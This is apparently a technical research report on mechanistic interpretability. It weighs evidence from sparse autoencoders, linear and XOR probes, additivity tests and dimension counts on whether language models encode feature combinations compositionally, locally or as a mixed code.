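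Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, measured how much products of latents improve an autoencoder. The autoencoder, which had 50,000 latents, first reconstructed activations from the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network then predicted the remaining error from a weighted sum of the active latents and from their products. It removed 23% of the error, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the weighted sum and 4.5% from the products. When Claflin trained the two networks together, the weighted sum alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this to 51.9%.

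These figures depend on the dictionary, so they are weaker evidence for plain addition than they seem. If the dictionary already has a latent for "the" in physics, that latent covers anything special about the pair and leaves nothing for a product to explain. A small product term therefore means that the model's activations are close to a sum of the dictionary's latents, some of which may already represent pairs. The sum's large share is also hard to interpret, because a weighted sum of latents could be folded into the original decoder. The share partly reflects how poorly that decoder suited Claflin's use of it, which kept only the 250 strongest latents on each token.

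### Comparing errors at equal size and sparsity

Good reconstruction alone cannot show which dictionary is better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that if a dictionary A and latent activations z reconstruct an activation as Az, then for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary AM with latent activations M⁻¹z gives the same reconstruction. Only a limit on how many latents may be active makes one choice better than another. A fair comparison therefore fixes both L0 and the dictionary size, then compares reconstruction error.

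With a dictionary of a suitable size, local and compositional codes would give very different results. For example, suppose there are 100 tokens and 100 subjects, with all 10,000 combinations equally common. A dictionary with one latent for each token and one for each subject has 200 latents and uses two at a time. If the model's code is compositional, this dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. If the model has 10,000 unrelated directions, the dictionary can at best use the average for each token and each subject, which captures about 2% of the squared length. A method built to return parts will return 200 latents in both cases, but they will reconstruct the activations only if the code is compositional.

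The model's prediction loss is another check. Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, so an autoencoder can miss a small component that later layers use. If a dictionary of parts reconstructs most of the activation, but the model's predictions get much worse when the reconstruction replaces it, the missing component may be specific to the pair.

Some published numbers come close to such a comparison. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 with the same penalty weight, and L0 hardly changed beyond the smallest sizes.

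| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |

In the last column, 0% means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. The error was 36% lower with 49,152 latents than with 3,072 at the same L0. This would happen in a local code because more pairs get their true directions, and in a compositional code because each merged latent represents what would otherwise take two, which frees the others to represent something else.

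The meta-SAE would allow a sharper test. One could replace every active latent with its four or so meta-latents, pass the result to GPT-2, and compare the prediction loss with that of an ordinary autoencoder with 2,304 latents. The ordinary autoencoder would need to have the same number of latents active on each token, which could be up to 170. If GPT-2 still predicted well with the meta-latents, the 45% of the directions that the meta-SAE fails to explain would matter little to the model. If it predicted much worse with the meta-latents but not with the ordinary autoencoder, the meta-latents would summarize the dictionary but not describe the model.

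Levinson's two autoencoders have the same size and L0. The one with the penalty had 9.3% more reconstruction error, and it raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary one. These differences are modest, and the penalty would probably worsen reconstruction somewhat whatever code the model uses, because the ordinary autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct well with 64 latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, a dictionary of mixtures could even reconstruct activations better than the true features when L0 was too low.

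A single L0 is therefore not enough to tell which code the model uses. If the code is compositional, a dictionary of parts should do worse than a dictionary of pairs when few latents may fire, and catch up once enough can fire to represent both parts of every combination. If the code is local, a dictionary of parts that is too small to hold the pairs should stay behind however many of its latents fire. Levinson's comparison covers only an L0 of 64. A more direct way to look for the pair's own contribution is to test, without a dictionary, whether the raw activation for a pair is the sum of its parts' contributions.

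## Why might a model use a local code after all?

A sparse autoencoder can produce pair latents from a compositional code, but there may also be reasons for a model to give a combination a separate direction, as Bricken and colleagues suspected. The arguments for this concern what later layers can read from each code and what certain kinds of training encourage. Most of them require only something weaker than a separate direction for every pair.

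### What one linear unit can select

A local code lets units in the next layer pick out more combinations of features, as Olah shows with coloured shapes. A single unit reading from a local code can respond to black circles and white triangles without also responding to black triangles or white circles. No single unit reading from a compositional code can do this, whatever its weights.

To prove this, give the unit a weight vector v and a constant b, and let it fire when its score is positive:

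f(c, s) = v·h(c, s) + b

In a compositional code, h(c, s) = u₍c₎ + w₍s₎, so the scores of the two stimuli that should make the unit fire add up to

f(black, circle) + f(white, triangle) = v·u₍black₎ + v·u₍white₎ + v·w₍circle₎ + v·w₍triangle₎ + 2b

Black triangles and white circles contain the same two colours and two shapes as black circles and white triangles, so the two pairs have the same total score. The unit therefore can't fire for both black circles and white triangles while staying off for both black triangles and white circles, because the total would have to be positive for the first pair and zero or negative for the second.

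In a local code with perpendicular unit directions, a simple solution is v = p₍black, circle₎ + p₍white, triangle₎ and b = 0. The score is then 1 for black circles and white triangles, and 0 for everything else.

A unit reading a compositional code can still select any colour, any shape or any single pair. To select only black circles, for example, it needs a threshold that neither black nor circle reaches alone. It fails only when it has to select black with one shape and white with another.

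Thorpe's sixteen stimuli form 65,536 possible sets. One linear unit can select any of these sets from the local code, which has sixteen units. It can select only 6,902 of them from the semi-local code with eight units, and 1,882 from the highly distributed code with four. The highly distributed code also represents pairs, so representing pairs is not enough to let a linear unit select any set. The pairs also need enough dimensions, so a local code in heavy superposition loses most of the advantage.

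### Do sharper predictions need a local code?

Bricken and colleagues applied similar reasoning to next-word predictions. If the transformer represents "the" and physics separately, each next word's logit has to be the sum of an effect of "the" and an effect of physics. They argued that the model might do better with sharper predictions than such a sum allows, and that these require a local code.

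Suppose there are four possible next words. The word "the" raises the logits of nouns by 2, and a physics context raises the logits of physics words by 2. "Electron" has a logit of 4, "diverges" and "kitchen" have 2 each, and "runs" has 0. A word's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four words. For "electron" this is e⁴/(e⁴ + 2e² + 1), or 78%. If the model can also add an interaction that raises the logit of "electron" by 2 only when "the" occurs in a physics context, the probability rises to 96%.

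| Next word | Effects of 2 | Effects of 2, plus an interaction of 2 | Effects of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| electron | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| diverges | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| kitchen | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| runs | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last column shows a problem with the argument. If both effects rise from 2 to 3, "electron" reaches 91% without any interaction, and if they rose to about 3.9, it would reach 96%. An additive code can therefore make the prediction for any one combination as sharp as we like.

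But larger effects also sharpen other predictions. In a text with no particular subject, "the" makes a noun 88% likely with an effect of 2 and 95% likely with an effect of 3. If 88% was correct, the model is now overconfident wherever "the" appears outside physics.

We can measure this with the model's prediction loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose the probabilities with the interaction are correct for physics. Raising both effects to 3 then lowers the loss on "the" in physics by 0.12 nats, but raises it by 0.04 nats on "the" elsewhere. The change lowers the total loss only if more than about a quarter of all uses of "the" are in physics texts, and the required share is higher once we count the harm to predictions after other words in physics. The actual share is surely much smaller, so an interaction would be the better solution here.

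This example assumes that the correct logits are not additive, which is an empirical question. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an additive code constrains only the differences between logits. In such a code, a physics context must raise the odds of "electron" relative to "kitchen" by the same factor after "the" as after "of" or "an". For function words, this seems roughly plausible. Bricken and colleagues' argument includes no estimate of how far real text departs from this pattern.

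In other cases, the departure from additivity is obvious. In English prose, a space usually follows a full stop but not the hyphen in "well-known". In neatly formatted code, a space follows a minus sign, which is the same character as the hyphen, but not the full stop between an object and its method. The correct prediction reverses between prose and code, as it does for black circles and white triangles, so adding separate effects for the context and the character can't give the right answer in all four cases.

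Even this doesn't require a local code. The model could keep its directions for the characters and contexts and add one more direction for "a space comes next". That direction would be positive for a full stop in prose and a minus sign in code, and negative for the other two combinations. The model could also use it for many other tokens and contexts. Bricken and colleagues' argument supports some departure from a plain sum, but that departure may be much smaller than a separate direction for each pair.

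### Combining the parts in later layers

A layer's position also matters. In Bricken and colleagues' transformer, the path from the MLP to the output is nearly linear, so any interaction in the logits has to arise in the MLP or in the attention block before it. A deeper model can keep "the" and physics separate in one layer and combine them in the next, because each MLP is nonlinear.

Even when a task depends on particular combinations of features, a model may not need a unit for each combination. *Computation in superposition*, a study of very small networks, gives an example with the names of eight famous athletes. The input has one unit for each first name and one for each last name, and the network must accept "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" but reject "Peyton Ruth". A linear unit cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot select black circles and white triangles.

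The study's first solution, built by hand, has six ReLU neurons. Each neuron fires for four of the athletes, and each athlete turns on exactly three neurons. The output adds up the active neurons and subtracts 2.5. "Peyton Manning" scores 0.5 and passes, while "Peyton Ruth" turns on only two neurons and scores −0.5. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so twelve are enough for 64.

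A six-neuron network trained on the task used this method in some neurons and a different one in others. In the second method, each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score. The two scores in a famous name add up to zero, and any mismatch activates one of two neurons that count as evidence against the name. If no first or last name belongs to more than one athlete, two neurons can handle any number of athletes.

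In this report's terms, the first method is arguably still a local code in superposition, because each athlete has a distinct pattern of three active neurons. The second is not, because every famous name produces the same zeros. Those zeros are enough for a yes-or-no decision, but a later layer could not use them to look up facts about Babe Ruth. A model has more reason to store a combination separately when it has to identify which one is present, as it does for a famous person.

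The two codes can therefore coexist in different parts of one model. The residual stream might hold "the" and physics as separate directions, while an MLP that reads from it computes something specific to the pair. Bricken and colleagues' latents came from an MLP, where such combinations are most likely, but some could have arisen elsewhere. For instance, one latent predicted the "19" in "COVID-19", and attention alone could in principle have done this.

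### Memorised examples

A model that recites a text word for word needs to recognise particular sequences of tokens. It could give each sequence its own neuron, but this would use up neurons very quickly. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) suggests that superposition makes such a lookup table more practical, because only one memorised sequence is present at a time, so the others cannot interfere.

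They tested the idea on the same type of small network that Elhage and colleagues had used, but limited the number of training examples. Each input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were present on average, and the network had to compress it into two dimensions. With few examples, the features' directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. With many examples, the network placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

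The first result is a local code, in which every combination of about ten features has its own direction. It arises without a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder's L1 penalty cannot be the cause. But two dimensions are a severe limit, and the network only had to reconstruct its input.

It was unclear at first what the network did with intermediate amounts of data. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) attributed the confusing results to poor optimisation. With better training, the memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. But beyond about 1,000, the network gradually shifted from storing individual examples to storing clusters of related ones.

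In comments published with the original paper, Adam Jermyn studied what makes a network switch to general features. Networks switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, even when the sparsity of their training data differed greatly. The amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made no apparent difference. The relationship was less clear in networks with more than two dimensions.

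Jermyn also repeated one example within a larger dataset. Two or three copies changed little. With five copies among 30,000 examples, the network stored that example along with four general features instead of the usual five. It had learned a mixed code, with general features for most inputs and a separate direction for one combination that came up unusually often.

Something similar may happen with fixed phrases in real text. In one of the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a series of latents that seemed to memorise part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a standard phrase in software licences. The latents were nearly binary and responded only in that narrow context. They came from autoencoders with an L1 penalty, so the same doubt applies to their directions as to those of other pair latents. But so few words can follow "A" at that point that adding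 a general effect for "A" to one for legal text would predict "PARTICULAR" poorly.

The word "the" in physics texts is a very different case. Both the word and the subject occur far more than ten times in the training data, and in so many combinations that the model has many chances to learn them separately. The word that follows "the" also varies from one text to another. If memorisation is the main reason for local codes, we should expect them more for stock phrases, names and boilerplate than for function words in a broad subject.

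### Holding several items at once

Psychologists had earlier proposed a different reason why a network might develop selective units. If a network represents each word as a pattern over the same units and holds two words at once, the patterns blend and it may be impossible to recover the words. This is usually called the superposition catastrophe. Here "superposition" means that several patterns are active together, not that there are more features than dimensions.

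In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, to hold several words at once. It learned units for individual letters and for individual words. The more words it had to hold, the more of these selective units it developed.

Bowers and colleagues call a unit localist if it stands for one thing, such as a letter. In the terms used here, units for letters form a compositional code for words, because a word is a combination of letters. Only the word units are evidence for a local code. Word units are useful when a network has to represent two words at once. If the active letter units are "c" and "d" at the start, "a" and "o" in the middle, and "t" and "g" at the end, the words could be "cat" and "dog" or "cot" and "dag". A unit for "cat" removes the ambiguity, just as a unit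 for "red triangle" shows which color goes with which shape when a red triangle is beside a blue square.

The group's next study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), found mainly letter units. The group combined ten first letters, ten vowels and ten last letters to make 1,000 possible words. They trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine words in order, using a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words. They also trained networks on the same vocabularies one word at a time.

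| Training | Vocabulary | Letter-selective units | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30 words | none | very poor |
| Lists | 300 words | for 23 of 30 letters | very good |
| One word at a time | 30 words | none | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 words | none | 100% |

The count of 23 uses a lenient threshold for selectivity, and a stricter one gives 14. Removing one of the selective units made the network fail on about a quarter of the words that contained that unit's letter, but on almost none of the others. The network therefore used at least some of these units, although it often had a second unit for the same letter and could still work with one of them removed.

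This study is evidence for a compositional code, since the network trained on lists learned the parts of words when its training words were varied enough, and could then repeat words it had never seen. With only 30 words, it seems to have resolved blends in favour of familiar words. That would be consistent with storing whole words as patterns across many units, which also counts as a local code under the definition used here. But the study measured only single units, so its results don't show whether the features behind those patterns were words or letters.

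The need to learn arbitrary associations seems to put little pressure on a model to use a local code. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) trained networks to link random inputs to random outputs. They varied the number of pairs, the number of hidden units and the density of the inputs, and found no selective units in any of 36 conditions. Selective units appeared only when the network learned to give several photographs of a face the same output. This test, too, would have missed a local code whose directions run across many units. With 500 input units and as few as 100 pairs, the random inputs were also distinct enough for a linear readout, so the network had little need to separate them further.

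A language model's need to keep several people or objects apart gives it little reason to use a local code for "the" in physics text. A transformer has a separate activation vector for each position in the text. Each position has one current token and usually one main subject, so there is seldom a second token and subject to confuse them with.

Nor is a unit for each pair the only way to keep items apart. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a method that uses two matrices, A and B, as slots. If x is the sum of "red" and "triangle" and y is the sum of "blue" and "square", the network stores

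r = Ax + By

Swapping the two shapes changes r, so r encodes which colour belongs to which shape. If the matrices are random rotations, a later layer can detect "red" in the first slot with the inner product ⟨r, Av₍red₎⟩. For ten colours, ten shapes and two objects, this takes 40 directions, compared with 100 for a direction per pair. Interference increases, because every feature now has one direction for each slot. A sparse autoencoder would probably find both directions for "red", and someone reading the dictionary could mistake the two latents for different concepts.

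### The costs, and a mixed code

A local code needs far more directions than a compositional code. Superposition lets the model represent them with fewer neurons, since only one of the pairs is present at a time. But the pairs interfere with one another, and the model still has to learn when each should be active and which next words it should make more likely.

A local code also takes more data to learn. If a model sees a million tokens, spread evenly over every pairing of 100 words and 100 subjects, it gets 10,000 examples of each word and each subject but only 100 of each pair. A pure local code has no direction for a pair that never occurs in training, whereas a compositional code can still add the directions for the word and the subject.

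In practice a local code may do somewhat better than this. Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out that a localist unit often responds to items similar to the one it represents. In a model of word reading, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". Similarly, if the directions for "the" in physics and "the" in chemistry overlap, some of what the model learns about one will carry over to the other. But if the directions for "the" in every subject share a component, that component is in effect a direction for "the", and the code is no longer purely local.

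This points to a third possibility, a mixed code, which Bricken and colleagues' second hypothesis leaves room for. The activation is then

h(c, s) = u₍c₎ + w₍s₎ + r₍c, s₎

where u and w are the general effects of the two parts, and r is the interaction residual, whatever the combination has beyond them. If r is zero for every pair, the code is compositional. If r is large and unrelated from one pair to the next, it is close to a local code. The extra direction for "a space comes next" is an intermediate case, in which r is not zero but many pairs share it.

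A mixed code avoids many of the disadvantages of a local one. The model can use the sum for rare and unseen combinations, and learn a residual only where a pair is common enough and the sum predicts badly enough. In the example with four words, the general effects bring "electron" to 78%, and r only adds the last 2 points to its logit.

On this account, r should be large for some pairs, such as "A" in the licence phrase or "die" in German text, and small for others, such as "the" in physics.

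## Can the geometry of activations tell the two codes apart?

A compositional code and a mixed code differ only in the interaction residual r, which researchers can look for in a model's raw activations without training an autoencoder. They average the activations for each combination, such as "the" in physics, and compare the positions of these averages. Some tests of these positions give the same result for a compositional and a local code, while another detects interactions so small that the model may not use them.

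### Why reconstruction cannot decide

Suppose a model represents three shapes and five colours with a compositional code, all fifteen combinations are equally common, and every part has a strength of 1. The activations are then fifteen points, one for each sum u₍c₎ + w₍s₎. A dictionary of eight part directions reconstructs all of them exactly, and so does a dictionary of fifteen pair directions, each pointing along one of the sums. Reconstruction error is therefore zero for both dictionaries and can't be used to choose between them.

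It would help to tell the two codes apart if the strengths of red and triangle varied independently, since a single latent for the pair can reconstruct only one ratio of red to triangle. But there is less of this variation in language. Some features vary by degree, such as how much a text is about physics, while others are either present or absent, such as whether the current token is "the".

Even in a compositional code, the activations don't fully determine the parts, because adding the same vector to all five colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged. The activations do determine differences such as u₍red₎ − u₍blue₎, so most of the tests use differences between combinations.

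If the pair directions in a local code happened to equal the sums, the code would produce the same fifteen points as a compositional code, and measuring the activations could not tell the two apart. The tests can only show whether the points are arranged like sums or like unrelated directions. The table gives the ideal results for three codes. In the local code, the fifteen pair directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The mixed code adds a perpendicular pair direction of length 0.5 to each sum.

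| Test | Compositional | Mixed | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "red", tested on familiar combinations | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Probe for "red", tested on a new shape | succeeds | succeeds | chance |
| Cosine between the blue-to-red changes in two shapes | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Interaction share of the variance | 0% | 8% | 57% |
| Dimensions that the combinations span | 7 | 15 | 15 |
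| Best accuracy of an exclusive-or probe | 75% | 100% | 100% |

### Probes and new combinations

A linear probe for "red" also succeeds on the local code, by adding up the three pair directions that involve red. Olah uses this case as a warning about probes.

The same problem affects a recent study of phrases such as "new record" and "alleged thief". In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of twelve language models. One task was to judge whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. Setting a new record implies setting a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief doesn't imply the arrest of a thief. The classifiers beat a random baseline across models and layers, and the team concluded that the models reliably develop compositional representations. But classifiers trained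 on a model with a separate direction for every phrase could also beat it. The comparison would distinguish the two codes only if the classifiers were tested on combinations missing from their training data.

A stricter test therefore trains the probe for "red" on circles and squares and tests it on triangles. Let the probe have weights v and constant b, so that its score is f(c, s) = v·h(c, s) + b. In a compositional code,

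f(red, triangle) − f(blue, triangle) = v·(u₍red₎ − u₍blue₎) = f(red, circle) − f(blue, circle)

The gap between red and blue scores is therefore the same for triangles as for circles. If the triangle direction overlaps with v, it shifts every triangle's score equally, which can push them past the threshold, so it's worth checking whether the probe ranks red triangles above other triangles, as well as how many it classifies correctly.

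In the local code, the probe's weights are a mixture of the directions for circles and squares. The triangle directions are perpendicular to all of these, so triangles of every colour get the same score, b. The probe will probably classify them all as "not red". With five colours, that is right 80% of the time, so the test needs an accuracy measure that gives red and non-red equal weight. The probe scores 50% on that measure.

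Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the accuracy on such a test cross-condition generalisation performance. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. The four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions.

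There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Ordinary probes could read most of these divisions from the neurons, including many with no obvious meaning, but few divisions passed the stricter test. Just before a new image appeared, the context and the previous trial's reward passed in all three brain areas. The previous action passed only in the two prefrontal areas, although an ordinary probe could still read it from the hippocampus.

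Ordinary probe accuracy was a poor guide to the geometry. In one prefrontal area, shortly after an image appeared, probes read the context with about 90% accuracy but performed at chance on new conditions. In the other area, before the image appeared, probes again had about 90% ordinary accuracy, but they also reached about 80% on new conditions.

The result supports a compositional code only if both parts pass. If activations only form two clusters, one for each context, a probe for context will generalise perfectly, but the activations encode nothing else for context to combine with. Even when both parts pass, the code may include an interaction between them. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues started with four combinations at the corners of a square, as in a plain sum of two parts, and moved the points off their common plane. The probes kept generalising under a surprisingly wide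 range of these distortions.

Bernardi and colleagues also compare directions of change with a parallelism score. For the coloured shapes, this is the cosine similarity between the change from blue to red in circles and the same change in triangles. The score is 1 for a plain sum and 0 for the perpendicular local code. If each pair also adds its own perpendicular direction of length ρ, the score is 1/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.8 for the mixed code in the table.

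Scores well below chance are informative too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a task in which people pursued prey on a screen. A classifier learned to tell left from right using neural activity for the person's own position. It scored 0.73 on activity for the prey the person chose and 0.32 on activity for the prey they didn't choose. The score of 0.32 means that the left-right direction was largely reversed for the unchosen prey. A plain sum can't produce this reversal, because the change from left to right would be the same for every object. The perpendicular local code can't either, because it would give a score near 0.5. The reversal is an interaction, but it is systematic, and a few directions could still describe it.

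### How much of the activation is additive?

To measure the interaction itself, write m for the mean of all fifteen combinations, h(c, ·) for the mean of colour c over the shapes, and h(·, s) for the mean of shape s over the colours. The interaction residual is

r(c, s) = h(c, s) − h(c, ·) − h(·, s) + m

The interaction share is the sum of ‖r‖² over all combinations, divided by the sum of ‖h − m‖². It is zero for a compositional code.

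For the perpendicular local code, we can find the interaction share by counting. Fifteen points can differ from their mean in fourteen independent ways. Four of these are differences between colours, two are differences between shapes, and the other eight are interactions. The code spreads its variance equally over all fourteen, so the interaction share is 8/14, or 57%. The other 43% of the variance is additive, even though the code represents each red pair with nothing in common with the others.

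For a grid of a colours and b shapes, this baseline is (a − 1)(b − 1)/(ab − 1). It is 33% for two colours and two shapes and 82% for ten of each, so a larger grid separates the codes more clearly.

The interaction share can also be low when the pair directions are substantial, because it is calculated from squared lengths. In the mixed code, each pair direction is half as long as a colour or shape direction, so its squared length is only a quarter as large. The averages for colours and shapes also include part of each pair direction. The interaction share is therefore only about 8%, even though every pair has its own direction.

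In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) applied this test to ten open language models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. They wrote documents of short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright", that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. Each sentence had two "timers", the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. They used three values of each timer, which made nine equally common combinations, and averaged the middle-layer activations for each combination.

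The interaction share ranged from 5.2% to 16.8%, with a mean of 10.1%. Some of this is sampling noise, because averages over a limited number of sentences never add up exactly. Simulated data with the same scatter but exactly additive averages gave 5.2%. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet shuffled the timer labels, the share rose to about 50%. A perpendicular local code would also give 50% on this grid, because four of the grid's eight independent differences are interactions.

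These models are therefore much closer to a sum than to a local code, although they seem to have a small interaction. If both timers had equally strong effects, an excess of five percentage points would correspond to pair directions about 0.4 times as long as the part directions. The interaction was too small to improve predictions for new documents. The additive model, fitted to half the documents, explained 81.0% of the variance among the combination averages in the other half. A model with a separate average for each combination explained 78.2%, because it also fitted more of the noise.

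The study also includes a version of the parallelism test. Moving from one value of the language timer to another changed the activation in nearly the same direction at every value of the topic timer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86. When the same change was measured separately in two halves of the documents, at a fixed topic-timer value, the similarity was 0.89, so noise accounts for most of the difference between 0.86 and 1. The topic timer was less consistent, with a similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.59 between the two halves. Its effect may depend on the language timer, but it was also much harder to measure. Linear probes identified its three values with only 40–53% accuracy, compared with 84–96% for the language timer.

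The additivity result distinguishes the codes here, but another of their results, which seems to favour separate parts, would also occur in a local code. For each timer, they found the plane through the average activations for its three values, removed that plane from the activations, and trained a new probe. Removing the language timer's plane lowered accuracy on that timer from 90% to 43%, whereas removing the topic timer's plane left it at 89%. In the perpendicular local code, the averages for the values of one timer differ in directions perpendicular to those for the other. Removing one timer's plane would therefore stop a linear probe from reading that timer but not the other, even though the code has directions only for pairs of values.

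In the real models, the two planes overlapped. The smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other timer. This is compatible with a compositional code, which adds its parts but doesn't require them to be perpendicular.

The same pattern held in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where the interaction share stayed between 12% and 16% with no clear trend across model sizes.

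### Counting dimensions

Sums of five colour vectors and three shape vectors span at most 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 dimensions, while fifteen unrelated directions span 15. The gap grows quickly with the number of parts, so this test is attractive for larger systems.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used it on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, which five hidden processes generated in parallel. At every step, each process emitted one of three or four symbols, and each combination of five symbols formed one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only an arbitrary number for each token, which didn't show that the token had parts.

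To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the hidden state of every process from the sequence so far. It can estimate each of the five processes separately, using two numbers for each, which takes 10 dimensions. Or it can keep an estimate for every combination of states, as a local code would, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Some of the 242 vary little, so 135 are enough to cover 95% of the variance.

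Covering 95% of the activations' variance took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full local code, but versions with 480 gave similar results. The model also learned to place the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The dimensions needed for each process separately added up to 14, close to the 12 needed for all five together.

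The compositional code was already present in the token embeddings. The embedding table had about 12 important dimensions, the number needed to write each token as a sum of vectors for its five symbols. The model had therefore learned the parts of its tokens from the patterns in which the tokens occurred.

This is strong evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce a compositional code without any pressure from a sparse autoencoder. However, the experiment strongly favoured that outcome because the five processes were independent, so a sum of parts lost no information and needed far fewer dimensions. The same code also appeared when processes influenced one another in ways that still let the model track each one separately.

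They then made the additive code lossy by replacing some tokens with random ones, so that each token is informative about either all five processes or none. Because random tokens can't be reliably distinguished from genuine ones, the best estimates for the processes depend on each other, and separate estimates miss this dependence. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 with 20% random tokens, but with more noise they later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

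Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts. A simpler possible explanation is that networks often learn the largest patterns in their data first, and the parts explain more of the variance than the links between them. In the noiseless experiment, the activations shrank below 10 dimensions before expanding again, so some of the early compression isn't specific to parts. Under either explanation, the order of learning resembles a mixed code that begins with a sum and adds interactions where they improve predictions.

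A dimension count is harder to interpret when the code is unknown. The mixed code has 15 independent directions, but after we subtract the overall mean, six dimensions account for 92% of its variance. With a 90% cut-off it would look perfectly compositional, but with a 95% cut-off it would need nine dimensions. A local code in superposition could also look compositional, because its fifteen overlapping pair directions could fit into seven dimensions.

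The additivity test works better under superposition. If the fifteen directions are random, the expected interaction is still 8/14 of the expected total variance, no matter how few dimensions they occupy. A low dimension count supports a compositional code mainly when the points also pass this test or the test for new combinations.

### Exclusive-or probes

The exclusive-or, or XOR, of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. For the properties "black" and "triangle", it is true of black circles and white triangles. The earlier proof shows that no single linear unit can select this set from a compositional code. It can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% if they are equally common. If a linear probe clearly beats 75%, the code is not a plain sum.

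In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) ran such probes on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had suggested that language models might represent the XORs of their features in certain settings, and Marks set out to prove him wrong. The inputs were true and false statements about where cities are, half of them negated. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and Marks took the activation at the final full stop.

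Probes could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" with near-perfect accuracy, although it is hard to see what use the model could have for it. The result held when Marks put the names at the end, and for other arbitrary pairs of properties. As a control, he split the statements into those with and without negation, and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. This removed the linear signal for negation, but a probe could still read the XOR.

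The same activations behaved much like a sum on another test. Marks trained a truth probe only on Alice's statements, and it worked well on Bob's. Truth probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones, which suggests that truth interacts more with negation than with the speaker's name.

A small interaction can explain both results. Suppose two properties each move the activation by +1 or −1 along their own axes, and their XOR moves it by +0.1 or −0.1 along a third. The interaction share is 0.01/2.01, or 0.5%. But if the random variation along the third axis has a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold at zero is five standard deviations from either value, so a probe would be right more than 99.99% of the time. An XOR probe's accuracy depends on the size of the interaction relative to the noise, while the additivity test measures it relative to the effects of the parts.

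Marks's plots fit this account. Negation and the speaker's name appeared along the first and third principal components, which are among the directions in which the activations vary most. Their XOR began to appear only after the sixth component.

Several replies suggested how a model might produce such a signal without needing it. One commenter proposed that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. For example, two properties may rely on some of the same attention heads, which contribute less to each when both are present. Any consistent difference is enough for an XOR probe to work. Another commenter passed artificial inputs through ten randomly initialised ReLU layers. XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each property, but not when it contained only one. An untrained network can therefore make XORs readable if its inputs are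 redundant enough.

Random mixing doesn't fully explain the result in LLaMA. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the name and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer exceeded 75%. The model therefore probably learned the interaction, perhaps as a side effect of other computations. Shah added that some XORs might be useful and others incidental, and that the useful ones should have larger directions. A third commenter thought early layers might compute many combinations in advance because it isn't yet clear which ones later layers will need.

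The finding may also not be universal. One commenter paired the name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and got above 90% for each property, but no more than 75% for the XOR. Another commenter, using Pythia-70m, found a score above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

Bernardi and colleagues had found a similar combination of results in a network they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Probes on the last hidden layer could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, with an average accuracy of 96%. The network had been trained on only two of these splits, and only probes for those two generalised to digits left out of the probes' training. Probes could also read more splits from the monkeys' neurons than a plain sum of context, reward and action would allow, so all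 of these systems look more like mixed codes than pure examples of either type.

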